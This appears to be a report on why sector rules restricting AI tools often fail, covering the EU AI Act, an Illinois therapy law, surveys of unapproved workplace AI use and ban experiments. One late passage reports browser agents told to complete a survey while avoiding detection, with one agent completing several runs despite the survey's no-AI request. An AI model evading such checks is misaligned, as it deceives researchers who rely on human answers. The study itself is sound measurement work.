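# Why sector rules restricting AI tools often fail to change what people use

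## Rules about using AI and rules about making it

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use at work, hospitals, courts, scientific journals, schools, employers and regulators have written rules about who may use them and for what. A sector rule is a restriction on AI tools that a regulator, professional body, court, publisher or employer sets for one profession, industry or type of institution. Most sector rules are rules on use, which place duties on the person or organisation using the tool. Rules on developers place duties on the company that builds or releases the model or product. Some rules on use change behaviour a good deal and others hardly at all.

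*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey in which a Swedish physician described using ChatGPT when a patient's symptoms fit no obvious diagnosis. The physician leaves out the patient's name, types in the history, examination findings and test results, and gets back a list of possible diagnoses. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, not sold for any particular profession or task, and no one has certified it as a medical device.

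When a doctor uses ChatGPT through a private account, OpenAI is the developer and the doctor is the user. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI tool into use, which would normally be the hospital, but this hospital has bought nothing and may not know about the account. Much of the trouble with rules on use comes from the lack of a clear deployer in cases like this.

### Four forms of rule

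The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, bans licensed therapists from letting AI interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication.

An approved-tool list, or whitelist, names the tools people may use and shuts out everything else. European law will have a rule of this type for public bodies. Under *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, a public authority that finds a high-risk AI system missing from the EU's database must not use that system. (Being in the database is a matter of registration, so this is a looser filter than a hospital's list of products it has vetted.)

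A disclosure rule permits AI use but requires the user to declare it. In Illinois, a therapist who wants to use AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose. The client must also consent, and clicking through general terms of use does not count as consent.

A result rule lets professionals choose their tools but holds them responsible for the finished work. Illinois comes close to this for office tasks. Therapists there may use any AI tool for scheduling, billing and routine messages, provided they keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use."

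How an inspector enforces a rule depends on which of the four forms it takes. To enforce a ban or a list, the inspector has to detect the use itself, and use on a private phone leaves no trace at the workplace. A disclosure rule depends on people reporting themselves. Under a result rule, the inspector can ignore the tool and check the work for mistakes, but only after they have been made.

### What "shadow AI" covers

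Shadow AI is the use at work of AI tools that the organisation or regulator has not approved. The name follows the older "shadow IT", which described staff using tools like WhatsApp or Dropbox for work without asking the IT department. The term covers situations that have little in common legally.

Some shadow AI use is forbidden, as when an Illinois therapist lets a chatbot counsel clients between sessions. Some isn't covered by any rule, as when a clerk drafts emails with ChatGPT in an office that has no AI policy. Sometimes the tool is approved but the way someone uses it is not. For example, a clinic licenses an assistant for writing session notes, and a therapist asks it to judge a client's emotional state, which Illinois prohibits. A survey about "unapproved tools" will count the clerk along with the first therapist, even though the clerk broke no rule, and will miss the second therapist.

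Definitions of shadow AI differ on which approvals a tool must lack. Petersson and colleagues apply the term only to tools that have not passed the assessment required by medical device law and that the organisation has also not procured, endorsed or supervised. By that definition, a hospital that bought ChatGPT licences for its doctors to use in diagnosis would have no shadow AI, even though buying the licences would not certify the chatbot. The broader definition, under which lacking either approval is enough, fits more sectors, and this report uses it.

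### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes a similar distinction between providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the text the European Commission publishes, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name, for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. This scheme has no separate role for an employee who uses the system.

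Diagnosing a patient is plainly a professional activity, so the law still applies when the doctor uses a private account. It is less clear whether the doctor or the hospital is the deployer, because the definition depends on whose authority the use falls under, and a hospital that doesn't know about the account has exercised little authority over its use.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have duties concerning the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), for example, companies that follow the EU's code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. Companies do this internally, so doctors don't have to know about these duties or comply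 with them.

Deployers have their heaviest duties when a system counts as high-risk. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and report the matter. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Deployers of ordinary systems have far fewer duties. Until this summer, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff were "AI literate". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to take measures to support literacy.

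A system is high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which covers recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, among other things. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the Commission's draft guidelines expressly cite software that ranks patients in an emergency department, but exclude tools that manage appointments.

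Whether the Act treats a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, a system would count as high-risk if the company presents it as useful for nearly everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the sales material contradicted it.

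If the developer clearly and consistently excludes medical use but a hospital adopts the chatbot for diagnosis anyway, the hospital may have modified the intended purpose, in which case it takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a high-risk use bears the burden. It even says that the user defines the intended purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a definition based on the provider's intentions. It also concedes that the draft creates a presumption against broadly marketed products that developers may struggle to rebut. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and the boundary will stay uncertain until it issues them.

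The summer's amendments also give developers a reason to write the exclusion. Under the version of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if someone else turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider stops being its provider but must still help the new one with documentation and technical access. The original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk.

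### What applies now

The same amendments moved the dates. The schedule below follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply | Who carries the duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | Providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules above | Providers and deployers |
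| 2 December 2026 | Prohibition of AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | High-risk uses in Annex III | Mostly providers, also deployers |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | High-risk AI in regulated products | Mostly providers, also deployers |

At the end of 2026, OpenAI already has enforceable duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, while the hospital's duties as a deployer of high-risk AI will not apply for another one to two years. The main reason for the delay is that companies were supposed to prove compliance by following technical standards, and the standards were not ready. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research note last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published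 one of the standards by then.

The newest prohibition, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, shows how lawmakers can cover both makers and users of AI in one rule. A provider breaks it by releasing a system made for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the material. Someone who makes holiday cards with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the rule, though the generator's provider may.

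### The uncertified chatbot in the clinic

The doctor's question falls under an older law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Petersson and colleagues argue that doctors who use ChatGPT or its general-purpose rivals for clinical reasoning are using software that lacks a legal basis for that use. They reason that software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or therapy is a medical device, which must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the regulation's safety requirements, before anyone uses it clinically. The CE mark shows that a device has passed, and none of these chatbots has one.

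The assessment is missing whether the hospital has no AI policy or has one that allows ChatGPT for diagnosis. Use that looks unregulated from inside the hospital can therefore be unauthorised under European law.

The argument is weak where it depends on the word "intended". A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can say it never meant the product for medicine, in which case the chatbot is not a medical device and selling it breaks no device law. One could also argue that device law doesn't apply to the doctor, who has merely looked something up. Petersson and colleagues, who are health and business researchers, word their interpretation of the regulation carefully. They call the use "unauthorized" and say some of it "may" be a violation. At a minimum, nobody has vouched for the chatbot as a diagnostic tool.

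Outside clinical decisions, the same researchers treat administrative use and self-education as technically legal, subject to the hospital's own controls. But the line between administrative and clinical use is unclear. One physician in the survey had ChatGPT turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. The researchers class this as administration, yet elsewhere they list patient communication among the uses that lack a legal basis.

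The Medical Device Regulation is formally a rule largely for developers, since the manufacturer has to get the device assessed. For doctors, it works much like a list of approved tools, where a tool needs a CE mark to be included.

### Two hard cases

Illinois's psychotherapy law is hard to classify as a rule about using AI or a rule about making it, because it is a sector rule with a central provision aimed at companies. Under that provision, no individual, corporation or other entity may offer or advertise therapy to the public in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. For a firm selling an AI therapist app, that is a rule on developers. The limits on what therapists may do with AI are rules on use, and they don't cover psychiatrists because they exclude physicians. Companies and therapists face the same maximum penalty of $10,000 per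 violation. It makes more sense to classify each provision separately than to classify the statute as a whole.

This law is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. Many people tell ChatGPT about their depression, and the Act places no duties on them. The Illinois General Assembly also exempted self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services," so a company that never calls its chatbot a therapist can argue that it offers no therapy. As in Europe, whether the rules apply depends heavily on how the maker describes its product.

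Suppose an insurance company buys access to a developer's model, builds a chatbot on it under the insurer's own name, and tells staff to use only that chatbot. This instruction is a rule on use, since it amounts to an approved-tool list with one entry. But the insurer has also put an AI system into service under its own name, so it is a provider as well as a deployer under the AI Act. The developer is still the provider of the model. If the insurer later uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, it will have both the provider's and the deployer's duties for high-risk systems from December 2027.

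Responsibility for enforcement is divided accordingly. The EU's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose maker also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The insurer's chatbot would normally fall to a national authority because it runs on another company's model. The division is less clear if the insurer hires a contractor to build the chatbot. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the phrase about having a system developed needs careful analysis, because it is unclear how much control over outsourced work makes the client a provider.

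One company can thus be under both kinds of rule at once, so the distinction has to be between duties rather than companies. It matters because the two kinds of duty take effect differently. When a developer changes its chatbot, the change reaches every doctor who opens it. When a hospital or regulator announces a rule on use, nothing changes until a doctor with a difficult case, alone with a phone, decides to act differently. The effect on safety depends on how many people do so and how much it helps when they do.

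## How much unapproved AI use there is

To judge whether a rule changes what people do, we need some idea of how many use unapproved tools. Published figures for this use, known as shadow AI, run from 15% of employees to "80 or 90%". The 15% is a misquoted Verizon statistic about something else, and the 80 or 90% is a guess by someone at an Australian infrastructure company. Most survey results fall between a fifth and two thirds. They differ largely because the pollsters asked different questions and calculated their percentages from different groups.

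The largest survey is an academic study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and received funding from the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting group KPMG. Fieldwork began in November 2024, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

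Companies ran the other surveys. BlackFog (2026), a data security firm, surveyed office staff in Britain and the United States. The computer maker Lenovo covered twelve countries in *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*, and PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) covered four. The news site Cybernews polled American workers, and the Journal of Accountancy reported the results in *Lurking in the shadows*. The advisory firm EisnerAmper asked people what they would do if AI were banned, and Accounting Today reported their answers in *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*.

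| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Fieldwork | Sample | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Audit and consulting (KPMG) | From November 2024 | 48,000 people, 47 countries; only those with jobs answered the work questions | Using AI at work in ways that contravene policies or guidelines, even if rarely | 44% of employees who use AI |
| EisnerAmper, in Accounting Today | Accounting and business advice | Summer 2025 | 1,017 US desk workers with degrees | They would use AI even if their employer banned it | 28.3% of people who already use AI |
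| Cybernews, in the Journal of Accountancy | Cybersecurity news | August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% of everyone asked |
| BlackFog | Software against data theft | November 2025 | 2,000 UK and US staff at firms with over 500 employees | Using AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% of everyone asked |
| Lenovo | Computers and managed security | December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 full-time staff at firms with 1,000 or more employees | Using AI beyond the IT department's oversight | "Up to one third" |
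| PagerDuty | Software for IT operations, including AI agents | April 2026 | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at firms with revenue of $500 million or more | Having ever used AI tools at work that they believed company policy did not allow | 66% of people who have used AI for work |

### Unapproved, forbidden and against policy

BlackFog and Cybernews would count a clerk who uses ChatGPT in an office without an AI policy. PagerDuty would not, because it asked about tools people believed were forbidden. Gillespie and colleagues would count someone who pastes customer records into an approved assistant against the firm's data policy, but BlackFog and Cybernews would not.

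Most of the unapproved AI use in the Cybernews data was not strictly prohibited. While 59% of respondents used unapproved tools, only 10% said their employer strictly prohibited doing so. Even if everyone under a prohibition ignored it, they would make up only about a sixth of the users. Another 23% said their company had no official policy, 16% did not know whether it had one, and 16% said it actively encouraged the use of unapproved tools. Among the users, 57% said their direct manager knew and was supportive, which would count as approval in many offices. Among executives and senior managers, 93% used unapproved tools, and some of them presumably have the authority to approve a tool.

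A survey by LexisNexis, a legal and business publisher that also sells AI tools, shows the same pattern. In that survey, 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal approval, while 28% said their organisation had no policy and 42% were not sure whether one existed.

PagerDuty's question comes closer to measuring rule-breaking, though it relies on what respondents believed the policy was and covers any time in the past. The 66% is a share only of people who have used AI for work, but the report's title attributes it to "office professionals" in general.

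Another reason to be wary of the 66% is that PagerDuty found that 48% of the rule-breakers had faced formal consequences, such as a warning or disciplinary action. Together, the two figures imply that nearly a third of all the office workers who had used AI for work had faced such consequences. That is hard to believe, given that only 22% of EisnerAmper's respondents said their employer monitored AI use at all, although EisnerAmper surveyed only Americans, and almost a year earlier. Perhaps many people read "formal consequences" loosely, in which case they may have read "not allowed" loosely too.

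Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents how often they had contravened policies or guidelines, on a scale from never to very often. Of the employees who use AI, 13% said rarely and 31% said sometimes or more often, a total of 44%. Since 27% of all employees never use AI at work, that would be about 32% of the whole workforce, or 23% without the "rarely" group. The survey also found that 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

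The highest survey figure in circulation also falls when the denominator changes. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. In the same study, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI, so those who brought their own tools were about 59% of all knowledge workers. Some of them may have had permission to use those tools.

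EisnerAmper's 28.3% is the share of respondents who said they would keep using AI under a ban, so it measures intention. A further 14.5% said they might. The figure may be too high, because respondents risked nothing by saying yes and had no warning from a manager to consider. It could also be too low, if people who expect to comply give in when a deadline comes. The survey covered only people who had used AI in the past year, so people with no interest in AI do not lower the figure. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that a ban would stop more than half of current users, which is less defiance than the headline implies.

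### What the sponsors' interests do to the numbers

BlackFog first published its 49% figure on 2 December 2025 in the release for ADX Vision, a product that detects shadow AI on employees' computers, and published the fuller survey results eight weeks later. Lenovo's release presents the company's managed device and security service as the remedy for what the survey found. PagerDuty (2026) ends its press release with a call by its chief technology officer to redirect employees to proven platforms with built-in governance, which PagerDuty sells. The outside expert who commented on the Cybernews results was the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells companies an AI platform, as Pressat's *The AI approval paradox* notes.

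A firm that sells detection software is more likely to let its commercial interest affect its choice of question and headline than to invent answers. More people say yes to "Have you used a tool that your employer hasn't approved?" than to "Have you used a tool that your employer forbade?", and the firm has no reason to prefer the narrower wording. It also has little reason to mention that much of the unapproved use takes place where there is no policy.

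Lenovo's headline is the clearest example of a figure that goes beyond the survey behind it. It calls 70% of enterprise AI "uncontrolled". In the text below it, 70% is the share of employees who use AI every week, and up to a third operate beyond IT oversight. It is unclear whether that means a third of all employees or a third of the weekly users. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* takes it to mean between one fifth and one third of all workers. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Uncontrolled Enterprise AI Use Increases Cybersecurity and Data Risks* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, seems to take it as a third of the weekly users, which would be about 23% of employees. The monitor lists this marketing survey as an "AI hazard".

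Academic funding gives some protection here. Gillespie's team says it worked independently of KPMG. It also publishes its questions, the full spread of answers and the share of employees who never use AI, so readers can recalculate the 44%. The commercial releases mostly paraphrase their questions.

The samples also differ in how often people use AI. In BlackFog's survey, 86% of respondents used AI for work at least weekly, compared with 31% in the Melbourne study. Part of the gap is because the surveys were a year apart, and part is because the Melbourne sample included many countries and small employers. People who like AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it. A sample with so many weekly users will contain a lot of unapproved use.

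### The Verizon figure

According to Verizon's annual study of security incidents, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 45% of employees now regularly use AI, "authorized or not", on their corporate devices. This figure is widely quoted as showing that shadow AI tripled in a year, from 15% to 45% of employees, and the executive summary puts it under a heading about shadow AI. But it includes employees who use only their company's licensed chatbot.

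The series measured the same thing a year earlier. DomainTools, a security company, reported the 2025 edition's figure as 14% and described it as the share of employees who routinely accessed generative AI on corporate devices.

The confusion appears to start with Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Its summary box says use of unapproved shadow AI tripled to 45%, but the text further down says frequent use of AI tools rose from 15% to 45%, which is closer to the report. The trade publication Verdict then wrote that the share of employees "using shadow AI" had jumped from 15% to 45%.

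At least one publisher caught the mistake. A page of statistics for security managers cited the 45% as a measure of unapproved tool use, then withdrew it and explained that Verizon had measured something different. The page now uses BlackFog's figure instead and is titled *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*. That figure does measure unapproved use, and the page identifies its source as a vendor.

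Verizon found that 67% of users reached AI services on company devices through non-company accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. If that proportion holds for regular users, about 30% of employees regularly use AI at work through a private account. Shadow AI also became the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data on leaks, with a share four times that of the previous year. This ranking is based on incidents, so it doesn't show what percentage of employees use shadow AI.

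### Surveys, monitoring and text detection

Software that monitors browsers and networks avoids the errors that come from people misremembering or lying in surveys. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai has bought. About 18% of employees at LayerX's customers wrote an AI prompt in a given week, and about 41% did in a given quarter. The weekly figure covers all AI use, approved or not, yet it is lower than most survey estimates of unapproved use alone.

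Surveys and monitoring can both be roughly right, since monitoring misses AI use outside the systems it covers. In PagerDuty's survey, half the respondents said they had used personal devices to complete work tasks with AI. According to Canale and Soulis, network monitoring also misses laptops outside the corporate network and models that run locally. Their detector runs on the computer itself, and in tests about one scan in three detected an AI agent that was active only intermittently.

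Monitoring alone also doesn't show whether an employer has approved the use, so Akamai and Verizon treat personal accounts as a stand-in for unapproved use. In the LayerX data, 47% of AI conversations ran through personal accounts. This can't be converted into a share of people, because a few heavy users account for much of the traffic. The average user had 36 conversations, while the top 5% had at least 144 each. Akamai and BlackFog sell security products, and their customers are not a random sample of employers.

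Researchers use text detection to estimate how much of a body of writing AI helped to produce, by looking for words and patterns that language models use unusually often. The method does not depend on writers' honesty or require access to their computers, so it suits public documents such as journal articles. It misses cases where a doctor asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses and then writes the notes unaided, and light editing can hide a good deal of AI writing. It also cannot distinguish a hospital's licensed assistant from a private ChatGPT account, so on its own it cannot measure unapproved use.

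All three methods do badly with AI features in software the employer has already approved. For example, an update may add automatic summaries to a meeting tool. Employees may not think of using them as using AI, network monitoring shows ordinary traffic to an approved supplier, and nobody has assessed the new function. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one of three main ways that shadow AI weakens security at operators of critical infrastructure.

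Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose interviews because they thought logs and surveys alone could not capture unapproved AI use. They spoke to 32 leaders at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organisations. The "80 or 90%" figure comes from these interviews and is a poor measurement, because managers were estimating what their staff do out of sight. Only one organisation reported no unapproved AI use, which it credited to early, comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. Blocking may well have worked there, but it could also have moved some use to private phones, where the organisation would not observe it.

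### Why a count of shadow AI cannot test a rule

Probably between a fifth and a half of employees at large companies now use AI tools that their employer has not formally approved. Even on company computers, a large part of AI use goes through private accounts. The number who knowingly defy an outright ban must be much smaller, because only 10% of Cybernews's respondents and 6% of employees in the Melbourne study reported being under one.

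Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees who use AI, 67% of those whose organisation bans generative AI admitted to the kind of behaviour that breaks policies, such as uploading company information to public tools. The figure was 56% under a policy that guides use and 33% where there was no policy. They conclude that outright bans may be ineffective.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because it leaves out employees who stopped using AI when it was banned. Suppose 60 of 100 staff use ChatGPT, the firm forbids it, and 40 of them stop. The ban has cut the number of users by two thirds, but the remaining 20 are all breaking policy, so a survey of AI users would find 100% violation where before it found none. Employers may also be more likely to impose a ban after an incident, in which case heavy or careless use came before the ban.

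The Melbourne study suggests that restrictions keep some employees from using AI. Of those who never use it at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. That is about 4% of all employees, which is not trivial when only 6% report a ban, though the two groups may not be the same people.

To measure a rule's effect, researchers need the remaining share, which is use under the rule divided by the use there would have been without it. A remaining share of 1 means the rule had no effect, and 0 means full compliance. If 40% of staff use a forbidden tool at each of two firms, the remaining share is 0.5 at a firm where 80% would otherwise have used it and 1 at a firm where 40% would have. A single survey taken after the rule would find 40% at both firms, so it could not show that the rule reduced use at only one of them.

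Estimating the other half of that fraction requires a measurement from before the rule, or from a similar group not subject to it. It also requires evidence beyond self-reports, since researchers who told crowd workers (people paid per small online task) not to use chatbots found that the ban changed the use workers admitted more than their actual use.

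## What happened when workers, students and a whole country were told not to use chatbots

To calculate the remaining share, researchers need to know how much people would have used chatbots without the rule, which they can't observe. A count from before the rule is a poor substitute when chatbot use is growing quickly, so they need a comparison group.

Suppose 30% of an office used ChatGPT in 2023, the employer then banned it, and a year later 30% still used it. If use at similar offices without a ban rose to 60% over that year, the remaining share is 0.5, meaning use was half what it would have been without the ban. A before-and-after comparison would miss this effect because it gives a remaining share of 1.

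Comparing employers has a different flaw, because employers don't impose bans at random. A firm whose staff handle bank records may be quicker to forbid chatbots, and its staff may have had less use for them anyway. That would make the ban look more effective than it was. The cleanest solution is to assign the rule at random.

Errors in measuring use also distort the share. People under a ban have a reason to hide their use, which lowers the estimate. Detection software produces false positives in both groups, which pushes the estimate up towards 1.

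### The crowd workers of July 2023

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe a randomised experiment on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people for short tasks. They asked 720 workers to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, for £10 an hour. People find this work tedious, and ChatGPT could already do it easily.

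Each worker was randomly assigned to one of nine groups of about 80. Three groups got no instruction about AI, three got an indirect one (to use their own words), and three were asked directly not to use AI. In each set of three, one group faced no obstacle to copying, one saw the abstract as an image that they couldn't copy as text, and one had copying and pasting disabled.

To estimate use, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also asked the workers afterwards whether they had used ChatGPT. The table gives the classifier's estimate, with admitted use in brackets.

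| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Indirect request | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

By the classifier's estimate, 87% of AI use remained after a direct request alone, and about 58% remained after a direct request plus either obstacle. Based on workers' own answers to the follow-up question, only 19% remained after the request alone, which would have suggested that the request removed about four fifths of AI use.

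The 0.87 is imprecise because, with groups of 80, the margins of error around 27.6% and 24.0% overlap heavily. Averaging over the three obstacle conditions gives a more stable remaining share of 0.76, since 18.6% of the workers who received a direct request used AI, compared with 24.4% of those who received none. The indirect request had almost no effect.

A third measure also shows that some workers hid their chatbot use. The researchers identified 31 people who had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted using a chatbot.

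The request may have worked better than the classifier suggests, because some of the summaries it flagged could be false alarms. In an earlier run with 168 workers, the classifier attributed to AI 9% of the summaries by people who had copied nothing. If all of those were mistakes, and every group's figure contains the same nine points of error, the remaining share falls from 0.87 to 0.81 for the request alone and from 0.58 to 0.37 for the request with an obstacle. This assumption is pessimistic about the classifier, since some of those workers may have retyped ChatGPT's answer, but it shows how much the combined result depends on the classifier's accuracy.

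Among summaries that the classifier judged human, the direct request also led workers to keep 6.2% fewer of the keywords that carried essential information.

These numbers are out of date. Chatbots can now read an image as easily as text, so one of the two obstacles has largely gone. The rule was also very weak, because the workers had no employer, no colleagues watching and no stated penalty.

### A repeat two years later

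*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid people on Prolific $1.25 to fill in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. Fifty people got the plain survey. Another fifty first saw a page explaining that the researchers needed real people's opinions and asking them to agree not to use AI.

Suspected use was 8% in the first group and zero in the second. That makes the remaining share 0, but the difference comes from only four people. If the request had made no difference, chance alone would have put all four in the same group about 12% of the time. Zero users among 50 is also compatible with a true rate of around 6%, so the remaining share could be as high as three quarters. Xu and Malkin call the result inconclusive but still recommend making the request, because it might have some effect and tells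 participants what the researchers expect.

The test also had less AI use to remove, with a starting rate of 8% compared with 27.6% two years earlier, when far fewer people used chatbots. The rate may have been lower because giving an opinion about drones is much easier than summarising a medical abstract. The detection method looked for people who copied the questions out and pasted text in, so it would miss anyone who retyped an answer from a phone.

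AI use was much more common on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small tasks, where Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of 49 workers as AI users. Instead of asking workers there not to use AI, they disabled copying and pasting for another 51 and estimated that at least 27.5% of those used it anyway. That is about a third of the rate without the block, but the true share could be higher because the block also removed the main evidence of AI use. About 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that those workers had switched off the survey's tracking script. Another 29% were nonsense, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, apparently typed in some cases by workers who could no longer paste in an AI answer.

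Firmer instructions don't always work either. In the online experiment behind *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), researchers told participants who weren't given an AI assistant not to consult outside sources, both at the start and just before the task. A pop-up reminded anyone who left the page that leaving was not permitted, but 31% of this group still left it. Because they could have left without opening a chatbot, the researchers also looked for other signs of chatbot use, such as a sudden jump in the length of the text.

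In February 2026, Xu and Malkin also tested browser agents, AI programs that operate a web browser for a user. They instructed each agent to fill in the survey, sometimes adding that it should avoid detection. On the plain survey, Anthropic's Claude agent finished 17 of 30 attempts and Perplexity's finished 21. On the version that asked people not to use AI, Claude finished none and Perplexity seven. (Google's Gemini agent refused every version.) A request that people can ignore stopped most of the agents, even though the user wanted the survey done, because the companies that built them had already decided how they would respond. The test was small, with three products and ten attempts per prompt, and a determined user could write a better prompt.

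### Danish employers

Crowd work is a poor model of ordinary jobs, and the best evidence on those comes from two surveys that the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard ran with Statistics Denmark in late 2023 and late 2024. Each time they invited 115,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including teachers, accountants, lawyers and software developers. About 25,000 people responded to each survey, though only about 18,000 completed the 2023 questionnaire.

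*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports that in the 2024 survey round, 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% said it allowed them, and only 6% said it prohibited them. The rest said there was no policy or that they didn't know. Among workers under a ban, the share who had ever used a chatbot for work was roughly one third of the baseline rate.

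Humlum and Vestergaard plot the share of workers under a ban who had used a chatbot for work, but they don't print the number, so it has to be estimated. About 60% of all respondents had used one at least once. If workers under a ban were a third as likely to have done so as everyone else, then about 21% of them had, against 62% of the rest. If they were a third as likely as workers whose employers did not encourage chatbots, 47% of whom had used one, the figure under a ban is nearer 16%.

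A remaining share of a third is a large effect, but it is a correlation. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers of the same occupation, age, gender and experience, which addresses the most obvious problem, that bans are more common among financial advisers and lawyers than among marketing staff. Firm age, size, productivity and ownership explain only about 1% of the remaining variation in who has a ban, which is mildly reassuring. But cautious managers might both ban chatbots and hire people who have no interest in them, and the Danish registers have no data on how cautious managers are.

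The survey relied on workers to report their employer's policy. About 18% didn't know it, and a worker who never wanted a chatbot may assume that the firm forbids them, which would make bans look more effective than they are. The survey also asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, which would make bans look less effective, because a clerk who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and stopped the day the ban arrived still counts as a user.

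The effect of a ban also depends on what it replaces. The revised version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), groups employers by what they do to promote chatbots. The right-hand column below divides the estimated 21% rate under a ban by the rate for each group. These ratios are rough because the numbers come from separate calculations.

| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot for work | Remaining share under a ban, by comparison |
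|---|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% | 0.5 |
| Provides a company chatbot only | 57% | 0.4 |
| Provides training only | 69% | 0.3 |
| Encourages use only | 76% | 0.3 |
| Does all of these | 93% | 0.2 |

Compared with saying nothing, banning chatbots might halve the number of people in a workplace who use them. The true effect could be slightly larger, because the comparison group, where use is 41%, includes some of the workplaces with bans. The difference between a ban and a full programme of licences and training is much bigger, but most of it comes from the programme, which raises use by 52 points from that 41%, while a ban lowers it by 20.

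Workers say that restrictions limit their use of chatbots. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), which covers the 2023 survey round, Humlum and Vestergaard report that many workers saw a use for ChatGPT in their jobs but ran into employer restrictions or felt they needed training. Bans were more common then, when firms were worried about confidential data and wrong answers.

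### Students, and who obeys

At workplaces that did not encourage chatbots, Danish women were about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used one. Encouragement narrowed the gap to 5 points. Under a ban, overall use fell to a third, but about 80% of the gap remained. On the estimates above, roughly a quarter of men and a sixth of women under a ban had used a chatbot.

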